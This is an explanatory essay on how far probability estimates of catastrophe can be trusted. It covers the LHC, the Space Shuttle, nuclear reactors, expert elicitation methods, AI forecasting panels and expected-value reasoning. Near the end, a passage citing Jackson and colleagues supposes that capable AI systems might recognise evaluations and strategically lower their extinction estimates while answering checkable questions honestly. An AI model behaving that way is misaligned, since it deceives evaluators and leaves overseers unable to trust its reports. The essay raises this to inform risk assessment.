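Ord and colleagues praise this approach because all three arguments have to fail for the danger to be real. If each has a 1-in-100 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake common to all three would raise that chance to about 1 in 1,000.

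There was some reason to worry about shared mistakes. Johnson notes that the five people who wrote CERN's final safety report all worked in CERN's own theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion".

Ord and colleagues then consider how safe the LHC had to be. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety case in 10,000 of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Nobody had offered an argument for a figure that low, so they concluded that the safety report should not settle whether the LHC was safe.

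The LHC has since run for years without harming anyone, but survival is a weak test of these estimates, as it is of any extinction forecast. The test is also weak because, on one of the 2008 study's assumptions, a black hole would need about 300,000 years to consume the planet.

### The Space Shuttle

Machines fail often enough to provide a better test. The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, says that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

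| Source | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| Flight record, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |
| NASA's later estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'.

The managers had evidence against their estimate before the accident. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design and 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials argued that those rockets had no crew, and that the chance of success with a crew was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They also treated earlier successful flights as proof of safety. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the boosters'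 rubber seals, one of which later failed and destroyed *Challenger*. In one case the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody fully understood them.

After 30 years of Shuttle flights, NASA used what it had learned to estimate the risk of its early missions. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, but eventually fell by almost a factor of ten. The retrospective estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12. At that risk, the chance of getting through the 24 flights before *Challenger* was only 12%, so either NASA was lucky or the retrospective estimate is somewhat too high. The engineers also seem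 to have been too optimistic about those early flights, though by far less than the managers.

Formal risk studies in the 1990s still underestimated the risk. A 1998 analysis put it at 1 in 234. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding) attributes much of this optimism to studies that modelled hardware but left out human error. Later decisions can also invalidate a model. Around the end of 1998, NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a rule against using Freon. More foam then broke off and hit the shuttle, which by the later estimate raised the risk by about 80%. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia*.

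Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett calculate in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the true risk before *Challenger* was about five times what a full assessment at the time would have found. From this and other cases, they suggest that the overlooked risks in a complex new system are typically four times as large as the known ones.

This fivefold correction is far smaller than the thousandfold correction in *Probing the Improbable*, but the two are compatible. Benjamin and colleagues intend their factor only for estimates that come from a thorough assessment and agree with the record of similar systems. An estimate without that basis can be wrong by a factor of thousands. A fivefold correction turns 1 in 60 into 1 in 12, but it would raise the managers' number only to 1 in 20,000, which is still far too low.

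### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published the first full assessment of the risk from nuclear power stations. They traced how failures of valves, pumps and other parts could combine to melt a reactor's core, and estimated the chance at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The American regulator then asked outside experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but said the study "greatly understated" its margins of error. They could not tell whether the estimate itself was too high or too low.

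One reason was that nobody can list every way a reactor might fail. Another was the treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affected every rod, it would be one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, which is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind", since there was no reason to take the one-in-a-trillion figure seriously. The ordinary mean would have been about 500 times as high.

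According to Science Applications, Inc.'s reply to the review, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the 1975 estimate's margins of error were indeed far too narrow, but the estimate itself was probably 12 times too high, making reactors look too dangerous rather than too safe.

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three accidents with melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 5,000 years of reactor operation, four times the rate estimated in 1975. If the 1975 estimate had been right for all those reactors, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 4%. The comparison is rough, because the 1975 study examined only two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design.

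Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as the kind of accident the study allowed for, and one accident in 15,080 years is close to the predicted rate. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments misled the operators, and at Chernobyl the operators took dangerous actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. On this reading, the study was roughly right about the dangers it included but left out the sources of most of the real risk.

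### How risky is a flawed argument?

The weakest part of the method is P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest number to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. With the scientists' figure of one in a billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the possibilities include:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Certain disaster | 1 in 1,000 |
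| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

They reply that even crude numbers show that one can't take the original estimate at face value. Anyone who uses a very low number for P(X | ¬A) has to defend it with another argument, which may also be flawed.

However, a flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger, so someone who finds one should return to whatever they would have believed without the argument. Johnson suggests that the upper limit on the LHC's risk is mostly the chance of an error in the safety case, perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. That is correct as an upper limit, but using it as an estimate would assume that any error in the safety case means the LHC will destroy the planet.

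A flawed argument could also overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but point out that an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more.

Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and the stakes are enormous. The paper answers that no one knows of any way a pencil could do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This works only when nobody has a plausible story of how one of the choices would lead to disaster. Critics of the LHC did have one, which is why Johnson rejects a physicist's joke that the collider might also produce dragons. But an inventive person can think of a mechanism for almost any disaster. A related problem is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger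 exploits the method by promising an absurdly large reward. The paper offers no rule for deciding which stories are plausible enough to count.

The paper's own argument might be flawed too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, in which case the right estimate is the scientists' one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right estimate is one in a million. The average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the scientists' figure.

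Very small probabilities can still be trustworthy. Lottery companies are right to rely on odds of one in many millions, because the calculation is short and they have tested it on a huge number of tickets.

### The same correction for very high estimates

Ord and colleagues briefly mention that their reasoning is symmetric, so doubts about an argument should lower an estimate close to 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that an argument about AI has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that the risk of catastrophe would be 5% if it is flawed.

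| Estimate if the argument is sound | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 77% | 70% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

Hubinger's 10% estimate hardly changes, and Soares's 77% falls only a little. The largest relative changes are at the two ends of the range. For the person who said 99.99%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 10.

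A credence is supposed to include all of a person's doubts, including doubts about their own reasoning, so this correction should not be applied to a credence that already includes them. But if Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% for "doom" does include them, it is an extraordinary claim. Suppose humanity would have an even chance of avoiding doom if his argument were wrong. The argument could then have at most a 1-in-5,000 chance of being wrong, which is a lower error rate than the one *Probing the Improbable* infers for published biomedical papers. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% has the same problem at the low end. If the risk would be 1% were his reasoning wrong, the chance that it is wrong can be at most 1 in 50,000.

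Independent arguments could justify that much confidence, as they partly did for the LHC. If two independent arguments for doom were each sufficient alone and each had a 1-in-100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be only 1 in 10,000. But most arguments that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity assume that people can't control something much more intelligent than themselves, so those arguments all fail if that assumption is wrong.

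## Does structured expert elicitation make the numbers more reliable?

Other experts can look for bad assumptions behind an estimate before anyone relies on it. Engineers and climate scientists often do this through expert elicitation, a formal procedure for asking experts for probabilities and combining their answers. The main versions differ in whether the experts talk to each other and in how much each person's answer counts.

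### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and, without consulting the others, writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower ones, leaving out names so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle.

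Structured elicitation is slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The US regulator's 1990 assessment of five nuclear power stations required several hundred experts and took several years.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method in which the experts talk to each other. Each person first investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate with a range. The group then sees all the answers and discusses them, mainly to share evidence and check that everyone has read the question the same way. Afterward, each person makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator aggregates these, usually by averaging, so the experts don't have to agree on a number.

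Discussion works well for clearing up misread questions and sharing evidence that only one person had. But people also drift towards the group's average without hearing a good argument for it, so their estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. The estimates may also not converge much, as happened in the 2022 tournament.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA panels usually give every expert's estimates the same weight. In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, an expert's weight depends on how well they answer test questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. For each question, the expert gives three numbers. They should think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third.

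These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bands. Write *n* for the number that actually fell in a band and *e* for the expected number. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the gap between them, which is equivalent to:

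*T* = 2 × the sum over the four bands of *n* ln(*n*/*e*)

An empty band adds nothing to *T*. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The organiser finds it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a perfect score is 1.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also has an information score. The organiser finds the smallest interval containing everyone's numbers and the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. Each band with probability *p* that covers a share *r* of the extended interval adds *p* ln(*p*/*r*) to the score. The total is zero for someone who spreads probability evenly over the interval, and it rises as their ranges get narrower.

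Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. Suppose four experts answer 20 questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They always give 50 as their middle number and differ only in how wide their ranges are:

| Low to high number | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.76 | 1.7% |
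| 40 to 60 | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 48.8% |
| 25 to 75 | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 48.9% |
| 8 to 92 | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.6% |

For the expert who answered 45 to 55, *T* is 2 × (8 ln 4 + 12 ln ⅔), or 12.4. A perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only 0.6% of the time, so this expert gets almost no weight despite giving the most precise answers. The expert who answered 40 to 60 was less well calibrated than the one who answered 25 to 75, but about three times as informative, so the two count almost equally.

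The organiser can also drop experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. To choose it, the organiser tries different cut-offs, scores the remaining experts' weighted average on the same 20 questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product.

### Does the weighting work?

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the method with equal weights in 45 cases, and Cooke's weights did better in 44. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they judged the results by calibration multiplied by information, the same product that sets Cooke's weights. This may have favoured his method.

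A fairer test is cross-validation, which sets the weights using some of the test questions and scores the result on the others. Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 more recent studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33, but the test still used Cooke's own score, which multiplies calibration by precision. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were better calibrated on the questions held back. Narrower ranges help if you need a precise answer, but calibration matters more if you mainly want to avoid overconfidence. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several other comparisons that found equal weights about as good or only slightly worse.

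Critics have also objected that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, so an expert can score higher by giving answers they don't believe. In the example, the expert who answered 8 to 92 could give one range certain to be too high and another certain to be too low. That would put one true answer in each outer band and raise the score from 0.24 to nearly 1.

The calibration score also assumes that the test questions are independent. Suppose an organiser asks for the inflation rate in 20 countries in a year when an unexpected war pushed up the price of oil. That single surprise will make even well-calibrated experts guess too low on most of the 20 questions. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, he estimated that 18 to 21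 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. His conclusions about individual experts, however, depended on how he modelled the links between questions.

This can change the weights a lot. If the 20 questions in the example were equivalent to only ten independent ones, halving *T* would raise the narrowest expert's calibration score from 0.006 to 0.10, and their weight from 1.7% to 15%. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't always help. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is equivalent to more than about 15 independent questions.

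### Can test questions stand in for extinction?

Cooke's method suits a subject like sea level because an organiser can test specialists on past ice loss, which involves the same glaciers and much of the same physics as future ice loss. Bamber and colleagues used the method in 2019 to ask 22 specialists how much the ice sheets would raise sea level.

Test questions for extinction from AI would have to cover things like benchmark scores, the number of cyberattacks or how quickly governments respond to accidents. Good answers would show who follows the subject closely, but not who can judge whether people would lose control of a far more capable system. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so weighting participants by that accuracy would probably have changed the extinction estimates very little.

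The test also doesn't measure how accurate experts are about very small probabilities. It counts how often the true value falls outside an expert's 5% and 95% points, which should happen only about twice in 20 questions if the expert is well calibrated. An expert could pass and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about events to which they assign a probability of one in a thousand.

### Conditional trees

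An organiser can also ask experts what they expect to see on the way to extinction, instead of testing them on other subjects. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 specialists in AI and existential risk for *Conditional Trees*. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would greatly change this probability. They could also branch from an event by supposing it had happened and naming what would change their estimate next.

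The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact conditions for a yes. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or stopping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of extinction if it happened and if it didn't.

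A question is informative if the forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 2% and thinks a certain event has a 10% chance of happening. If the event would raise their estimate to 11%, its absence must lower it to 1%, so they expect to move by 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. Another event might raise their estimate to 50% but have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. They expect to move by only about 0.1 points in that case, so the second question is less informative even though the event would raise their estimate more.

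McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how informative its answer would be, as a percentage of the maximum possible. They compared 13 of the new questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut people off from assets, voting or movement | 3.55% |
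| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% |
| Best of the existing questions | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than every existing question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the existing ones. But even the best question scored only about 6%, and it concerns a disaster in which many people have already died. The evidence is also thin, since eight people answered quickly about very unlikely events. The specialists interviewed were all highly concerned about AI, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of prior opinion.

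With these trees, forecasters say in advance what would change the 2% estimate, but the estimate itself is no more accurate. In 2030, researchers will be able to check whether the forecasters changed their minds as much as they had said they would.

### Expert panels on AI risk

The most detailed expert-based models of AI risk so far concern cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) proposes multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. If 100 gangs each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $200,000, the annual damage is $10 million. If AI raised every factor by half, the damage would rise fivefold, to about $51 million.

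Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). For one of them, nine security experts estimated how much each factor would change if attackers had AI systems able to solve test tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts followed a version of IDEA, giving ranges in two rounds with a discussion in between. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to produce a distribution for the total damage.

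The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and attacks than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a count has no upper limit. They also disagreed more as the test tasks got harder, which took them further from any AI they had seen in use. In the models, the AI systems of the time already increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet, and say they published them partly to help experts pinpoint where they disagree.

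A second panel might have given quite different figures. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, two panels of security experts answered the same questions about how often attackers with AI help would succeed in developing malware. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points.

Much larger panels have other problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Even assuming companies and governments take practical precautions, the panel gave five risks more than 10% and all 24 more than 5%. A 5% chance for each would imply a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe if the risks were independent, but they aren't, and some overlap. For example, an AI system that helps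 someone make a bioweapon could count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities".

The answer format may also have pushed the numbers up. The experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone with no idea who spread it evenly would give catastrophe 20%. The panel's average probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, one of the two risks it rated most severe, was 21.5%. The 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, only shows how much that average might change with a different sample of similar experts. A bigger panel would narrow the interval without correcting any mistake the experts share. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

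*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the gaps in AI risk models. The main gap is the lack of past catastrophes to test the models against. Most models also assume that their factors are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Modelling these connections is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five factors to 45 with ten. Since no one can model every scenario, many totals are better read as lower limits than as estimates of the whole risk.

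The workshop's participants thought several rough models might be more useful than one detailed model. Two models could give very different estimates of the annual damage and still show the same precaution reducing it most. That would be enough to choose between precautions, but not to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release.

### AI systems as panellists

Few experts understand both AI and a field such as virology, so researchers have started using language models in place of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five roles, including malware analyst, intelligence analyst and compliance officer, and took it through the Delphi rounds with another AI system as facilitator. An AI panel can answer hundreds of questions, and researchers can rerun it whenever new evidence appears.

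Lorenz and Fritz tested panels run on language models on questions with known answers, using the published scores of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and had a panel estimate it from the others. Panels that ran on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while averaging the other agents' scores was off by 12 to 20. These panels' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Most of this accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, which shows that the panels had used knowledge about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

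The panellists were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The test was also fairly easy, because most hidden scores fell within the range of scores the panel could see. On one benchmark, the largest error was for a hidden agent that had outperformed every agent shown. Estimating the probability of extinction requires extrapolating much further beyond known cases.

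Assigning five roles to language models is also not equivalent to consulting five experts. In a study of ransomware, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average before any feedback, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the roles differed by only 0.5 points and the models by 4.4. Most of the variety therefore comes from using several companies' models, and a panel that runs on one model can look unanimous because all its estimates come from the same source.

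A rerun can expose a badly worded question, as it did in the ransomware study. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. Human experts thought the question was about the size of a payment, but most of the AI panellists started from the average over all victims, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

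### AI forecasts of catastrophe

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is the AI forecasting project that Harford described and Tetlock works on. It takes the median answer from four leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches every week, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the medians for 10 September 2026 with the answers the institute's human expert panel gave in May and June. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

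| Event | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

For 2050, the four models' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Harford gave the median as less than 5%, perhaps because a later weekly run had changed it. With only four models, a change in one or two estimates can shift the median noticeably.

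The best reason to take these forecasts seriously is the models' record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that by August AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting competition.

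But this record, like a superforecaster's, comes from ordinary questions, which don't show whether a forecaster can judge the risk of extinction. There is also reason to doubt AI forecasts about AI in particular. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute also found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. AIRO relies on conditional questions to estimate how the risk would change if AI improved faster. Its models estimated that faster progress over the following six months would multiply the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by about 1.4.

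### Does agreement show accuracy?

Language models can agree with each other far more than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers: how likely is AI to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment? The models' median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

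This agreement is very weak evidence that 10% is right. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If 241 forecasters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is no more accurate than the average of two independent forecasters. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that more capable models may have learned more about what AI can do, but the study doesn't show this.

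Agreement between AI systems and human experts has a similar weakness. If the experts overestimate a risk tenfold, a model that learned from their writing will probably overestimate it too, and the match will look like confirmation. Agreement can justify using an AI panel as a cheap substitute for a human one, but the AI panel will share the human panel's mistakes. Agreement is also a loose standard, because human panels can disagree with each other. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of one human panel on average, much closer than the two human panels were to each other. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat agreement with experts as supporting evidence, and require a panel to pass tests with known answers first.

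Those tests would not catch every problem when the subject is AI itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them and could then give strategically biased answers. A system that expected high estimates to lead to restrictions on AI could answer every checkable question honestly and lower only its estimate of the probability of extinction.

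## Should such probabilities be multiplied by enormous stakes?

People who distrust all these percentages can still argue that extinction deserves attention, because even a small probability multiplied by eight billion lives gives a large number. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made this argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026). He reasoned that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his colleague Jacob Tsimerman had set up, without knowing how worried he ought to be.

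An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of saving everyone saves 8.3 million lives in expectation, although by far the most likely result is that the mathematicians make no difference. This calculation requires the risk to fall by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. Reducing a 10% risk by 0.1% of its size, to 9.99%, would save only 830,000 lives in expectation.

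An insurer can rely on expected values because gains and losses average out over thousands of policies, but extinction can happen only once, so there is nothing to average over. To accept Gowers's argument, one has to think that a 0.1% chance of saving a thousand people is as good as saving one person for certain, even if the choice never comes up again.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Gowers counts only people who are alive now. Longtermists, who think that our effects on the far future matter most, also count everyone who would never be born. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) collects several estimates of that number. The lowest estimate below comes from the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, and the two highest from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The last column applies Gowers's 0.1 points to each estimate.

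| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive now | 8.3 billion | 8.3 million |
| Future people, if birth rates stay low | 30 billion | 30 million |
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 | 10^13 |
| People throughout the Solar System | 10^27 | 10^24 |
| People throughout the Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^33 |

The choice of row can change the answer by a factor of about 10^26. Soares's and Thorstad's probabilities of an AI catastrophe are about as far apart as any in the field, but they differ by a factor of less than four million.

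The larger populations can dominate the expected value even when they are given a low probability. Suppose someone gives the Milky Way figure a one-in-a-million chance and is otherwise sure that only 30 billion more people will ever live. The expected number of future people is then 10^30, to which the 30 billion adds almost nothing. The result depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million probability, the number this person has the least evidence for.

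### Pascal's mugging

A dishonest person can exploit anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if the victim refuses. If the victim gives the threat a probability of one in 10^20 and the stranger claims that 10^30 people will die, the expected death toll from refusing is ten billion. If the victim lowers the probability, the stranger can claim that more people will die.

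Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

One reply is that the risks cancel out, as with the dropped pencil, because the stranger might just as easily kill people if the victim pays. This works only if the risks cancel almost exactly, since a difference of one part in a billion would still leave an imbalance of ten lives in the first example. A better reply is that the probability should fall as the threat grows, because it is much harder to believe that someone can kill 10^30 people than that they can kill one. This protects the victim only if the probability falls at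 least as fast as the number of people threatened rises.

The comparison with a mugging is unfair to Gowers, because the eight billion people in his example are real. It is fairer to arguments that rely on the bottom rows of the table, where an author can make the stakes a billion times larger by assuming that humanity settles the Milky Way and not just the Solar System.

### The option that looks best

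Even honest estimates can mislead. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that project will overestimate its value by an average of 0.85. With 100 such projects, the highest estimate averages 2.5.

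The curse biases choices towards the options people understand least. Imagine 100 charities that each do £1 of good per pound. Researchers have measured 50 of them well, with a standard error of 10p, and 50 badly, with a standard error of £1. The highest estimate will be about £1.22 of good per pound in the first group and about £3.25 in the second. A donor who trusts the estimates will nearly always choose a badly measured charity and think it more than twice as good as it is.

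Errors in estimates of extinction risk are usually far larger than that. If the standard error is a factor of ten, the highest of fifty estimates will typically be almost 200 times too high. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what one would have believed without it, and giving noisier estimates less weight. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the starting belief is the same for each, this lowers the numbers without changing which option comes first. But an estimate for AI safety research is very noisy, while one for malaria nets is fairly precise, so the correction can reverse their order.

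### Pulling noisy estimates back

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the same idea against donors who thought that preventing extinction must beat every other cause. His 2011 GiveWell essay, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, uses restaurant reviews as an example. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging 5. A beer-rating site adjusted for this by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. The same formula gives the first restaurant 4.70 and the second 3.97.

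For charities, he uses a prior, meaning what one believes about the value of actions before seeing the estimate. This prior is a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate *X* has an error with standard deviation *s*, the adjusted value is *X*/(1 + *s*²). An estimate of 10 becomes 5 when *s* is 1, and about 0.1 when *s* is 10.

A mugger's claim, *X*, is so rough that its error is as large as *X*. The formula then gives *X*/(1 + *X*²), so bigger claims count for less. A claim of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001, and a claim of a million to about 0.000001. Karnofsky points out that people who allow a 99.99% chance that such an estimate is worthless think they are being very cautious. They would still value the claim of a million at 100, which is 100 million times his formula's result.

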